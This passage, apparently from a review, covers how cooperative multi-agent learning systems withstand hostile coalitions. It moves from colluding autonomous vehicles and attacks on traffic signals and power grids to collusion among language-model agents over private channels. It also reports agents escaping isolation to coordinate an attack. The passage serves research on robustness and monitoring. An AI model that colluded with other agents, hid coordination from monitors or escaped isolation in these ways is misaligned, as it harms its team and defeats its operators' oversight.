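Joint control seems to make the difference. *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025) describes a small simulation in which a single learning car joined 21 human drivers who had settled into stable routes. The car learned to choose the same route as the driver it replaced, and traffic returned to its original pattern.

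Cars that learn separately can still put others at a disadvantage. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt. Each human driver first chose among four routes for 300 days. Autonomous cars then replaced 40 percent of the drivers and trained for 10,000 simulated days. Each autonomous car trained on its own reward, so they did not form a fleet with a single objective.

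When the autonomous cars minimised only their own travel time, their trips became 3.7 percent shorter and the human drivers' trips became 1.7 percent longer. Overall, trips became 0.5 percent shorter, whereas in CollusionVeh the losses far exceeded the gains. The human drivers could not adapt because their route choices followed a fixed pattern once the autonomous cars arrived.

Psarou and colleagues then added a social term to each car's reward:

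$$r_i = -e_i - \beta \sum_{j \ne i} \left(e_j - e_j^{-i}\right).$$

Here $e_i$ is car $i$'s travel time, and $e_j^{-i}$ is what vehicle $j$'s travel time would have been if car $i$ had not been on the road. This resembles the difference reward used to assign credit within a team, but it also counts people outside the team. If a car takes 300 seconds and delays others by 200 seconds in total, its reward with a weight $\beta$ of 0.1 is $-320$.

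With that weight, the human drivers' trips were 1.1 percent longer than before the autonomous cars arrived, instead of 1.7 percent. The paper also states that the autonomous cars did better, but their improvement only went from 3.74 to 3.79 percent, and the standard deviation across three runs was about 0.7, so the data don't support that claim. Doubling the weight helped the human drivers by another 0.1 percentage points and reduced the autonomous cars' improvement by 1.3 points.

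Calculating the social term takes a lot of computation, because each car requires a separate simulation with that car removed. About 414 cars over 10,000 days require 4.1 million extra simulations. Applying the term only to the 40 percent of autonomous cars that most influence traffic kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers and required about 40 percent fewer simulations.

This shortcut also gives car owners an incentive to free-ride by switching off the social term, if they can. When only the most influential 10 percent of autonomous cars had the term, their trips became 0.2 percent longer than before, while trips in the selfish autonomous cars became 4.2 percent shorter.

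In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) analyse altruistic autonomous cars, which try to minimise everyone's total travel cost, alongside human drivers who minimise their own travel time. They derive conditions under which the altruistic cars lower the total cost, leave it unchanged or raise it. They also prove that, if costs rise convexly with traffic, a central planner who routes the altruistic cars together reaches the same equilibrium as cars that choose for themselves.

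A city would first have to know that a fleet was coordinating its routes. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) presents a method that uses only measurements of total traffic to estimate how many fleet vehicles are on each road. According to the paper, drivers who all follow the same navigation app can have a similar effect to a fleet of autonomous cars, and the app's routing method may be secret.

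### Signal controllers, platoons and power grids

Among coalitions in traffic control, signals that favour their own district most closely fit the definitions in this subject, but there is the least evidence about them. Suppose a town retrained its signals to count only queues inside its boundary. The signals at the edge could hold incoming cars on red, leaving the queues to the neighbouring towns' signals, whose policies are frozen. Nobody seems to have measured how much the town would gain or its neighbours would lose.

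The nearest research concerns signals that fail. *MalLight* (2024) studies networks in which some signals stop working and their neighbours have to compensate. It argues that controllers trained only on their own junction's traffic cope badly because their training doesn't reward them for helping other junctions. Unlike colluding agents, however, broken signals don't adapt to their neighbours' behaviour or coordinate with each other.

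Larger studies have disturbed working controllers, but have not targeted selected groups of them. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments, including tasks based on real traffic and power-grid data. Its action disturbances replaced either 10 percent of every agent's behaviour or 20 percent of a single agent's. Policies that withstood one kind of disturbance could fail under another, and those that withstood disturbances to the whole team did not always withstand an attack on one agent. Results for one agent or for all of them are therefore a poor guide to what three colluding signals could do.

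Platoons are groups of vehicles that travel close together and coordinate their speed by radio. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (Eslami and Pirani, 2025) uses control theory to show when an attacker can steer a platoon along a chosen path without being detected. This depends on which vehicles communicate with which, and on how they follow one another. There also appears to be no published test in which several members of a platoon trained by reinforcement learning turn against the rest.

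Power-grid studies come closer, because some give one learner control of several devices. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (2018), an early demonstration, gave an attacker control of every tap changer, a device that adjusts a transformer's voltage, and gave a defender control of the generators and loads. Both were learning, and the attacker pushed voltages more than 5 percent above normal. The agents were very simple, and they were opponents from the beginning, so the study did not test betrayal within a team.

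In *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022) gave a single learner control of the solar inverters at three points in a simulated grid. Controllers at six other points followed a fixed rule to keep the voltage steady. The attacker saw only local measurements and knew nothing about the grid's layout, but it learned to push the voltage outside the permitted range by exploiting the other controllers' reactions.

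One learner controlled all three inverters, so they were effectively a hostile coalition, but the controllers they faced had never trained as a team. Veith and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation made the attack easier. They gave the inverters an unusually large output and left out the grid's inertia and some of its operating rules. A real operator would have disconnected the attacker almost immediately.

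*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) tests trained controllers, but only one at a time. In most runs, a trained adversary could cause a blackout with a single attack. Adversaries trained against one controller also succeeded against others, so keeping a controller's code secret would not protect it. One controller earned a higher reward in normal conditions but appeared more fragile under attack, so an operator can't judge robustness from everyday performance.

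## Training choices that make a team more or less robust

Designers who want a robust team usually expose it to attackers before deployment. In adversarial training, an attacker learns to lower the team's return while the team learns to protect it. If the designer knows which agents will form the hostile coalition $C$, the goal is the max-min objective

$$\max_{\pi_{-C}}\; \min_{\pi'_C}\; V(\pi'_C, \pi_{-C}).$$

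The inner minimisation finds the coalition's most damaging behaviour, and the outer maximisation finds the policies with which the remaining agents do best against it. However, designers rarely know which agents will turn hostile, or whether any will.

### Assuming the worst of every teammate

The most cautious response, in which each agent treats all its teammates as enemies, destroys cooperation. In the traffic example from the first section, a signal that releases a line of cars beside a cooperative neighbour earns $-13$ on average, while one that holds them earns $-20$. A signal that assumes the next light will always be red expects $-40$ from releasing, so it always holds. It therefore loses 7 points on average at each decision beside a cooperative neighbour. If every signal does the same, no cars move between junctions.

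M3DDPG, a method from 2019, uses a weaker worst-case assumption. Each agent trains as if its teammates' actions had all shifted slightly in the most harmful direction. This prepared agents poorly for a single teammate that misbehaves completely. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, tested M3DDPG in a StarCraft II battle of four Marines against three, with one of the four turned hostile. The hostile Marine walked away from the fight and drew two teammates after it, leaving one Marine to face all three opponents.

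ROMANCE (2023) trains the team against an evolving population of attackers. It selects attackers both for how far they lower the team's return and for how much they differ from one another, so the team cannot prepare for just one kind of attack. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested ROMANCE on a battle of eight Marines a side. ROMANCE raised the share of games won from 71 to 90 percent under the kind of attack it trains on, but the same team won only 11 percent under an attack of a different design.

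### Inferring which teammate is hostile

Suppose 4 percent of neighbouring signals turn hostile and show only red. A signal that always releases its cars earns $0.96 \times (-13) + 0.04 \times (-40) \approx -14.1$ on average. A signal that could identify the hostile neighbours and hold its cars only beside them would earn about $-13.3$. Both figures are far better than the $-20$ earned by a signal that always holds its cars.

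EIR-MAPPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, aims for the better of these two results by having each agent estimate who is hostile. Let $\theta$ record which agents are adversaries, and let $\hat\pi$ be the adversaries' policy. The agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid h)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi)\Big],$$

where $p(\theta \mid h)$ is the probability of each possibility given the agent's history $h$. Earlier robust methods, in Li and colleagues' account, in effect used the starting probability $p(\theta)$ throughout, whatever the teammates went on to do.

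In the traffic example, a signal starts with a 4 percent suspicion of its neighbour. A cooperative neighbour shows red one time in ten and a hostile one always does, so a single red light raises the suspicion to

$$\frac{0.04 \times 1}{0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.1} \approx 29\%.$$

Releasing cars now earns about $-21$ on average, slightly worse than holding them, so the signal holds them. If the neighbour then turns green, the estimated probability that it is adversarial drops to zero and the signal goes back to releasing cars. A cleverer adversary would take longer to identify because it would turn green whenever few cars were waiting.

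Real agents don't know their teammates' policies, so they can't apply Bayes' rule exactly. EIR-MAPPO trains a network to make the estimate:

1. At the start of each training episode, choose one agent to be the adversary for the whole episode.
2. At each step, every agent's belief network uses that agent's own history to estimate who the adversary is. The simulator knows the answer, so training can correct the estimate directly.
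3. The cooperating agents act on their histories and beliefs, and the adversary acts to lower the team's return.
4. A critic learns the value of the actions the agents actually took, including the adversary's.
5. Both sides update their policies, the adversary quickly and the team slowly, so that the team always trains against an attack close to the best one available.

Li and colleagues prove that the two-speed update converges with probability one under certain conditions. They also show that a fully cooperative team always has a best policy that is deterministic, but the best robust policy may have to act partly at random because an attacker can exploit a predictable defender.

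Li and colleagues tested teams on three tasks. The first was a simple repeated game in which agents had to match actions in one state and choose different ones in another. The second was a foraging task in which four agents collected three food items on a 12-by-12 grid. The third was the battle of four Marines against three. After training, they froze each team and trained a new adversary against every member in turn, so this was a best-response audit with a coalition of one.

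EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three tasks, and matched a version that was given the adversary's identity. Without an adversary, it performed about as well as ordinary MAPPO. It beat the comparison methods by about 6 percent in the first two tasks and 25 percent in StarCraft, averaged over several disturbances, including random actions and noisy observations.

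The most informative comparison is with an otherwise similar method that had no belief network. Without the network, two damaged Marines in one battle retreated when the adversary stepped forward, as if it were coming to shield them. The enemy then killed a weaker teammate they had left exposed. With the network, damaged Marines retreated only when a healthy and trustworthy Marine took their place.

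The method's theoretical advantage over a fixed starting probability is guaranteed only in the long run, once beliefs have settled on the truth, and a short episode may end before that happens. The free-riders that waited until the last quarter of an episode before claiming suggest that an adversary could exploit this delay by cooperating until it is too late for the team to respond.

These experiments did not include coalitions. Li and colleagues describe the extension to several adversaries as straightforward, and the notation does allow for it, but the learning problem gets harder. A team of 25 has 25 possible lone adversaries and 2,300 possible groups of three, and the members of a group could divide the harmful actions among themselves so that none of them looked especially suspicious.

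### Attacks that follow the helpers

Wolfpack, which Lee and three co-authors introduced in 2025, attacks several agents in sequence. The name refers to the way wolves hunt. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the attack works as follows:

1. A learned model predicts the moments at which an attack would do the most damage.
2. The attacker changes the action of one agent.
3. It looks for the teammates whose policies change most in response, which are often the ones trying to compensate.
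4. It changes their actions too.

WALL, the defence paired with the Wolfpack attack, trains a QMIX team under that attack. On six StarCraft tasks, teams trained with WALL won between 83 and 99 percent of games under Wolfpack, compared with between 15 and 67 percent for teams trained with QMIX alone.

Wolfpack is the closest of the training attacks to a hostile coalition, because it coordinates harmful actions by several agents towards one goal. But its victims change during the episode, as RTCA's do, and have no policies of their own for working together. A fixed group of signals that had learned to cooperate with one another might find weaknesses that Wolfpack doesn't expose.

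### Cutting the links between agents

The interaction-breaking framework, or IBAL, which Lee and colleagues presented in 2026, prepares a team for the loss of coordination itself. The attacker splits the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and tries to stop them from influencing each other. It measures influence by mutual information, which has two parts here:

$$I(\mathbf{o}'_{1}, \mathbf{a}_{1}; \mathbf{a}_{2} \mid \mathbf{h}) = I(\mathbf{o}'_{1}; \mathbf{a}_{2} \mid \mathbf{a}_{1}, \mathbf{h}) + I(\mathbf{a}_{1}; \mathbf{a}_{2} \mid \mathbf{h}).$$

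Here $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$ are the two groups' actions, $\mathbf{o}'_1$ is the first group's next observation, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the joint history. The first term on the right measures how much the first group's observations depend on the second group's actions. The second term measures how closely the two groups' actions are related. The attacker lowers the first term by hiding parts of the observations and the second by changing actions.

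Training runs in a loop:

1. Before each episode, pick a group size at random between zero and $K$, which is at most half the team. Draw a random group of that size as $G_1$.
2. At each step, hide the features of each agent's observation that reveal most about the other group, by setting them to zero. With one Marine facing away from seven teammates, so to speak, the attack hides 35 of its 80 features.
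3. Let the agents choose actions from what they can still see.
4. With some probability, replace the actions of agents in $G_1$ with those that have least to do with what $G_2$ is doing.
5. Update the team with QMIX, and update the networks that estimate mutual information.
6. Once the team succeeds in at least 80 percent of episodes, raise the highest attack probability by a tenth.

The last step keeps training from being too pessimistic by not assuming the worst from the start. Group size matters for the same reason. Lee and colleagues found that attacks on large groups could make training too hard, and they limited the attacked group to one agent in the three tasks with the fewest units.

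The interaction-breaking attack never tries to lower the team's return directly. This avoids a weakness of attacks that search for the lowest-valued action, which rely on QMIX's unreliable value estimates for poor actions. Those attacks often made units move back and forth, while the interaction-breaking attack made them retreat steadily and made a support unit stop healing its teammates.

The table compares four training methods on two tasks. Each figure is the percentage of games won, averaged over five seeds. "Evolved attack" is the type of attack used to train ROMANCE. The mixed team has seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac.

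| Team | Training | No attack | Evolved attack | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines | QMIX alone | 92.8 | 70.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| | ROMANCE | 98.1 | 90.0 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 18.8 |
| | WALL | 96.5 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 13.5 | 25.4 |
| | IBAL | 99.3 | 97.6 | 79.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| Mixed team | QMIX alone | 98.6 | 65.6 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 51.0 |
| | ROMANCE | 94.8 | 88.5 | 57.2 | 4.2 | 71.9 |
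| | WALL | 95.9 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 | 77.1 |
| | IBAL | 99.7 | 92.7 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 92.7 |

Much of IBAL's overall lead over WALL comes from the interaction-breaking attack, which IBAL trained against. Averaged over all six tasks and all six attack conditions, including no attack, IBAL won 91 percent of games and WALL won 78 percent. Without the interaction-breaking attack, the averages are 92 and 91 percent. WALL, which trained against the Wolfpack attack, did better than IBAL against it in four of the six tasks.

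The games with a missing unit are better evidence, because none of the methods had trained on them. With one unit disabled, IBAL won 82 percent of games in the battle of two Stalkers and three Zealots, and the best of the eight other methods won 8 percent. However, the test probably resembles IBAL's training more than the others', because an agent whose teammates' features are all zero is in much the same position as one whose teammates are absent. Lee and colleagues also used games with a missing unit when they compared group sizes, which may have slightly favoured IBAL.

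IBAL's advantage was smaller outside StarCraft. In a foraging task with five agents, the interaction-breaking attack cut plain QMIX's success rate from 80 to 48 percent and IBAL's from 83 to 70 percent. The best alternative had a 57 percent success rate under attack.

In IBAL, the perturbed group can include up to half the team, but it isn't a coalition, because its members have no goal of their own and the attack picks a replacement action for each of them separately. An attacker must also be able to blank out what other agents see, which colluding traffic signals normally could not do. IBAL therefore tests whether a team can manage when many members stop contributing, as they might in a widespread fault. It is weaker evidence of how a team would handle a group that keeps interacting with its teammates in order to exploit them.

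Lee and colleagues prove that training under a given attacker is equivalent to ordinary training in a modified environment, so QMIX can be used unchanged. The equivalence holds only for that attacker. None of the three methods was designed to resist a coalition that seeks its own profit, and unlike trimmed averaging, none protects learning from false messages. The league training described earlier, which kept trained free-riders close to a fair share, is still the closest thing to a defence against such a coalition.

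### Ordinary settings

Every training run also involves dozens of choices that designers usually make for speed or performance. Li and colleagues measured the effects of such choices in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2025. They trained three algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that updates agents one after another) on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotor drones, traffic signals and voltage control.

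The study started from a default configuration and changed one of 15 settings at a time, which gave 34 configurations. Using five random seeds and 27 test conditions for each task brought the total to 82,620 experiments, most of which tested the same trained teams under different conditions. The whole study took about 230,000 GPU hours.

Li and colleagues distinguish robustness, the return a team earns during a disturbance, from resilience, the return it earns afterwards, starting from the state the disturbance left. If a fault gives a grid of traffic signals false readings for ten minutes, robustness measures how bad traffic gets during that time, and resilience measures how well the signals clear the jam once the readings are correct again. A team can have one without the other, for instance if it copes with steady noise but has never learned to clear a jam.

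In half of the 18 tasks, the settings had a stronger effect on the results than the choice of algorithm. Several common practices did harm on average:

- Parameter sharing lowered cooperation, robustness and resilience.
- Generalised advantage estimation, which blends short-term and long-term estimates of how good an action was, did the same. Li and colleagues suspect that sparse and variable rewards magnify its errors.
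- PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets as rewards grow or shrink, also lowered all three, though its effect varied between tasks.

Giving the critic a higher learning rate than the policy improved all three measures. Using Leaky ReLU, an activation function that passes on a small signal where the standard one outputs zero, also improved all three. Li and colleagues argue that Leaky ReLU helps because, with the standard function, units that stay at zero throughout training can switch on unexpectedly when a disturbance produces unfamiliar inputs. More exploration during training helped MAPPO and HAPPO but had mixed effects on MADDPG.

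Early stopping, which keeps an earlier version of the team if it beats the final one, also helped, but the selection rule partly guaranteed this result. The rule picked the version with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, so that score could not be worse than the final version's. To get the same benefit, a designer would have to test the team under the disturbances repeatedly during training.

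When Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 53 percent, robustness by 35 percent and resilience by 60 percent on average. The same settings also raised robustness by 66 percent in teams trained with ERNIE, a method that discourages policies from reacting strongly to small changes in their observations. The gains may be smaller under disturbances that were not used to choose the settings.

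That matters because, as noted in the section on traffic control, robustness carried over poorly between kinds of disturbance and between one agent and the whole team. Li and colleagues call these conditions uncorrelated, but their statistical tests support only the weaker claim that correlations are lower between kinds of disturbance than within them.

Two papers disagree about whether EIR-MAPPO is robust to disturbed observations. The paper that introduced the method reports that it withstood noisy observations without having trained on them. The empirical study cites it as a method that resists harmful actions but remains vulnerable to disturbed observations.

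Training history seems to explain some of the differences in robustness between algorithms. MADDPG adds noise to actions throughout training, and its teams coped best with disturbed actions. MAPPO and HAPPO teams coped better with disturbed observations. Good cooperative performance correlated with robustness under mild disturbances, but the correlation weakened as the disturbances grew more severe.

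### Sharing networks and messages

In an important exception to the finding on parameter sharing, a follow-up analysis found that sharing benefits teams of identical agents, and Li and colleagues recommend it for them. In additional tests on three standard benchmarks, sharing helped only in StarCraft. It did worst in networks such as traffic and voltage control, where each location needs its own strategy.

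Li and colleagues also argue that a shared policy is more exposed to attack because each agent is trained on the assumption that the others follow the same policy. A shared policy may also be easier for a coalition to exploit. If three signals collude and the other 22 all run one network, a way to exploit one of the 22 may work on the rest. The study doesn't test this because it never disturbed a chosen group.

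Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment remains the clearest comparison for communication. Their selfish agent gained when it could send messages and did worse than its teammates when it could not. A designer could reduce that risk by removing messages the team doesn't need, though how much this would hurt honest cooperation depends on the task.

### Whose reward each agent learns from

A signal can train on its own reward, on its own and its neighbours' rewards, or on the whole team's. This choice could affect what a coalition can take, because it determines how much an agent will give up for others.

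Suppose signals A and C stand on either side of signal B. A and C each lose 3 points if their queue is left uncleared, but either can clear its own queue and lose only 1. B can clear both queues at once, but loses 4 points by doing so. The team loses the fewest points, 2 in total, when A and C clear their own queues.

Now A and C form a coalition and leave their queues alone. If B trains on a neighbour-weighted reward with weight $\alpha$, it compares its own cost of 4 with a benefit of $6\alpha$:

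- With a weight of 0.75, the benefit is 4.5, so B clears the queues. The coalition gains 2, and the team loses 2.
- With a weight of 0.5, the benefit is 3, so B does nothing. A and C lose 3 each where they could have lost 1.
- With purely local rewards, B never helps, and there is nothing to exploit.

Even at the higher weight, a signal gains nothing by acting alone, and as in the three-agent game, two must act together. If only A leaves its queue, B does not help, because 4 is greater than $0.75 \times 3 = 2.25$.

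If $\alpha$ is 0.75 and applies once for every block of distance, B gives signals two blocks away a weight of 0.56 and would not help them in this example. Under a full team reward, it would help any pair in the network. A narrower scope might therefore confine a coalition's influence to its surroundings. But it would also stop B from helping A and C when they really could not clear their own queues, even though helping would save the team 2.

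No published experiment has tested this reasoning, and the available studies compare scopes only on performance. In *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, Zhao and Li (2026) conclude that when an agent updates its policy, it should count the rewards of exactly those agents its actions affect, because leaving out an affected agent biases the estimate of an action's value and including an unaffected one adds noise.

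Their own training results, from trying different scopes in four kinds of artificial game, are less clear-cut. In one game, the most rewarding action for an agent harms the agents downstream of it, much as a traffic signal can push its queue onto the next junction. Teams trained on individual rewards ended with a return of $-159$, and including just the nearest neighbours' rewards raised it to $+158$. In the other three games, scope hardly mattered, and a wide one sometimes lowered the return slightly. Agents in those games already bore some of the harm from their own actions, so they had less to learn from other agents' rewards.

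How a method assigns credit among agents can matter more than whose rewards it includes. Goel and colleagues simulated the five-by-five traffic grid and found that trips averaged 395 seconds when signals trained on their own rewards and 386 seconds when they also used their neighbours' rewards. The average fell to 310 seconds when each signal learned from its estimated contribution to the neighbourhood's reward. Better credit assignment makes cooperation more effective, but it might also give a coalition more cooperation to exploit.

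Zhao and Li also trained signals in a traffic network of 196 intersections. The result they emphasise there concerns a different kind of scope, the number of agents grouped together when limiting policy updates. Methods based on proximal policy optimisation calculate the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clip the ratio if it moves too far from 1. Designers can calculate a ratio for each agent, or multiply the ratios of a neighbourhood or the whole team. In a large team, small changes in each ratio can multiply into a large one. If every agent's chosen action becomes 1 percent more likely, each ratio is 1.01, but the product over 196 agents is about 7. With a typical upper limit of 1.2, clipping would discard that update.

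On the 196-intersection network, training collapsed at standard settings when it used the product of the whole team's ratios, but proceeded normally with individual or neighbourhood ratios. A city that trains hundreds of signals together has good reason to avoid the team-wide product. The experiment included no coalition, so it provides no evidence about which of the three choices is most robust to one.

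### The choices compared

Win rates in the table are for the six StarCraft tasks. Plain QMIX won 93 to 99 percent of those games when nothing interfered.

| Choice | Evidence | Kind of coalition tested | Cost when no coalition is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | Lee and colleagues: 90% wins with eight Marines under the attack it trains on, 11% under interaction-breaking | None; an outside attacker changes actions | Little visible: 95–99% wins |
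| Inferring who is hostile (EIR-MAPPO) | Li and colleagues: close to the highest possible reward under attack in three tasks | One hostile agent, trained against the frozen team | About the same performance as MAPPO |
| Training against Wolfpack (WALL) | Lee and colleagues: 83–99% wins under Wolfpack, 0–26% under interaction-breaking | Several agents attacked in sequence, with changing victims | Little visible: 96–99% wins |
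| Interaction-breaking training (IBAL) | Lee and colleagues: 78–92% wins under its own attack, 25–99% with one unit missing | Random groups of up to half the team, with no goal of their own | None visible: 99–100% wins; slightly longer training |
| League training | Savcı: a trained free-rider took 1.2–1.5 times its fair share | One to three free-riders using one policy | 98% of the resource delivered, against 100% for a team that always yields |
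| Separate networks for each agent | Li and colleagues' empirical study: more robust on average over 18 tasks | None; one agent or all agents disturbed | Worse results if the agents are identical |
| Faster-learning critic, Leaky ReLU | The same empirical study: better robustness and resilience | None; one agent or all agents disturbed | None; cooperation improved too |
| Neighbourhood reward in place of own reward | Zhao and Li: return rose from −159 to +158 in one game | None | Flat or slightly lower return in three other games |

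## Coalitions among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, like those behind chatbots, to read messages, choose actions and run software tools. Developers usually build a team by giving each agent written instructions that state a common goal. They rarely train the agents together, so an agent's policy usually hasn't been fitted to its teammates' behaviour, as it would be for traffic signals trained jointly. Most experiments on these teams therefore apply to jointly trained policies only by analogy.

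Colluding vehicles needed about a thousand simulated episodes to learn an attack, but language-model agents can agree on a plan in a few messages. Their behaviour can also change without training, because their earlier messages and results stay in the text they read before each action.

### Training language models on one reward

*Avalon-M1* (2026) trains a team of language-model agents on one collective reward, with no separate credit for individuals. According to the paper, few other methods do this. Most either train only the agent that plans the work or estimate how much each agent contributed.

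The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding among five ways in which teams of language-model agents exploit their rewards, and compares it to the "lazy" agent problem described in the first section. It also describes how training with a proxy reward for working in parallel may lead the agent in charge to start extra agents that do no useful work.

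*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) sets out the incentive behind free-riding. If effort $e_i$ by agent $i$ raises the team's output $Y$, but the agent receives only a share $\alpha_i$ of the increase, it has no reason to make the effort when

$$\alpha_i \frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i} < c_i'(e_i),$$

where $c_i'$ is the cost of a little more effort. Suppose a warning costs an agent 3 points and earns the team 10. An agent with a one-fifth share gets 2 points back and stays silent. If its own reward is the full team reward, it gets 10 and sends the warning. Full sharing removes this motive for free-riding, provided training can tell that the warning made the difference.

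Agents that share a reward can still free-ride if they also have private costs. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) analyses two-player games of this kind and proves that free-riding declines as players become more averse to the risk that their partner changes its behaviour. A free-rider loses heavily if its partner stops working, so a cautious player does some of the work itself.

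The free-riders in the survey and the proof are single agents. The more detailed evidence on groups comes from teams whose agents share a goal only through their instructions.

### Regret as a measure of collusion

*Colosseum* tests such teams on distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each agent makes its choices once and the team receives a single score. The score is a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on only some of the choices:

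$$F_n(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x}_{S_k}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is everyone's choices together, and $\mathbf{x}_{S_k}$ is the part that affects function $k$. $F_n$ is the nominal objective, the one the designer intended. A coalition may have a separate objective $F_c$, and its members then act as if they were maximising

$$(1-\lambda)F_n(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda F_c(\mathbf{x}).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ they are loyal to the team, and with $\lambda = 1$ they ignore its goal.

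The main measure of harm is overall regret, $F_n(\mathbf{x}^\star) - F_n(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$, which is how far the team's result falls short of the best possible one. Here $\mathbf{x}^\star$ is the best set of choices and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the set the agents chose.

Suppose agents A, B and C must each claim one of four software tasks. The table shows how many points each agent would add to the team's score. An agent that claims a task another agent has taken loses 12 points.

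| Agent | Documentation | Testing | Review | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 11 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In the best plan, C writes the documentation, A does the testing and B does the review, for a total of $11 + 5 + 5 = 21$. Suppose A and B privately agree to claim documentation and testing, and tell C that the review is also taken. C then settles for the bug fix, and the total is $8 + 7 + 2 = 17$.

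1. Overall regret is $21 - 17 = 4$.
2. An individual agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. For A and B, this is 0.
3. C could have claimed the review, so its regret is $5 - 2 = 3$.
4. Coalition advantage is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it, or $3 - 0 = 3$.

Coalition advantage differs from coalition gain, which is 5 here because A and B earn 15 instead of 10. If C had checked and found the review free, its regret and the coalition advantage would both have been 0, but A and B would still have gained 5. In this version of the game, coalition advantage includes what outsiders are talked out of but not what the coalition takes by claiming first.

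### Talking about collusion and acting on it

*Colosseum* tested 19 models in its main experiment. The researchers picked two agents at random from each team and gave them a private channel, which the instructions presented the same way as the public one. In a second condition, they also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. They compared both conditions with teams that had only the public channel. Another language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

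| Condition | Coalition advantage rose | Collusion score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction to collude | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |

The first row is weak evidence that a private channel leads agents to collude. If the channel made no difference, coalition advantage would still rise in about half the models by chance, and a rise in 11 or more of the 19 would happen about a third of the time. In *Colosseum*'s own statistical test, the private channel clearly raised the collusion score, by an average of 0.51. It raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31, but the 95 percent confidence interval, from $-0.52$ to $1.19$, includes zero.

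Even the rise in collusive talk may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. On one of the scoring scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one example message in *Colosseum*, an agent tells its partner which task it will take and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a good teammate would. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

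One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain in its actions. When the researchers retested it on 50 random seeds, up from 10, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its first result was high, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

Agents that discussed colluding often failed to act on it, a pattern *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi-K2 agents planned together but gained little, even when they chose their tasks before everyone else. Across the 19 models, larger increases in collusive talk did not correspond to larger increases in advantage. An operator who reads only the messages could therefore flag harmless pairs and miss those that gain an advantage.

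A coalition's influence depended heavily on its members' jobs. In a simulated hospital network, self-interested coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage while overall regret stayed near normal, so they would be hard to spot from the team's score. When the researchers told similar coalitions to sabotage the team even if they did worse themselves, overall regret rose from 0.04–0.09 to 0.16–0.3, on a scale where 1 is the worst result. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less effective because they controlled less.

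Persuasion did not reliably lower the coalition's regret. *Colosseum* calls misleading advice presented as help the most consistent tactic, but its detailed results show that this tactic lowered average coalition regret in only five of nine combinations of model and communication network. Claiming authority did equally well. In the worst cases, claiming authority or trading favours more than doubled the coalition's regret, because both members pursued the same task.

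Monitoring the private channel worked much better. A language model read the messages between pairs of agents told to collude and posted any plotting it found to the public board. Over 40 paired runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. In a separate test, showing every agent a reliable record of a colleague's availability cut the share who believed a false claim about it from 8 in 40 to none. Checking a vehicle's report against a road detector is the same remedy.

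An operator can monitor only the channels it knows about. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages in July 2026. It reports that some 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

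### Collusion that outlasts its reward

*Colosseum*'s agents make only one round of decisions, so its results can't show how long collusion lasts. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, followed pairs of agents over repeated episodes of a game that Shi and colleagues designed. Each agent tests a piece of code and decides whether it has a bug. The two then exchange short messages and accept or reject each other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete work log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

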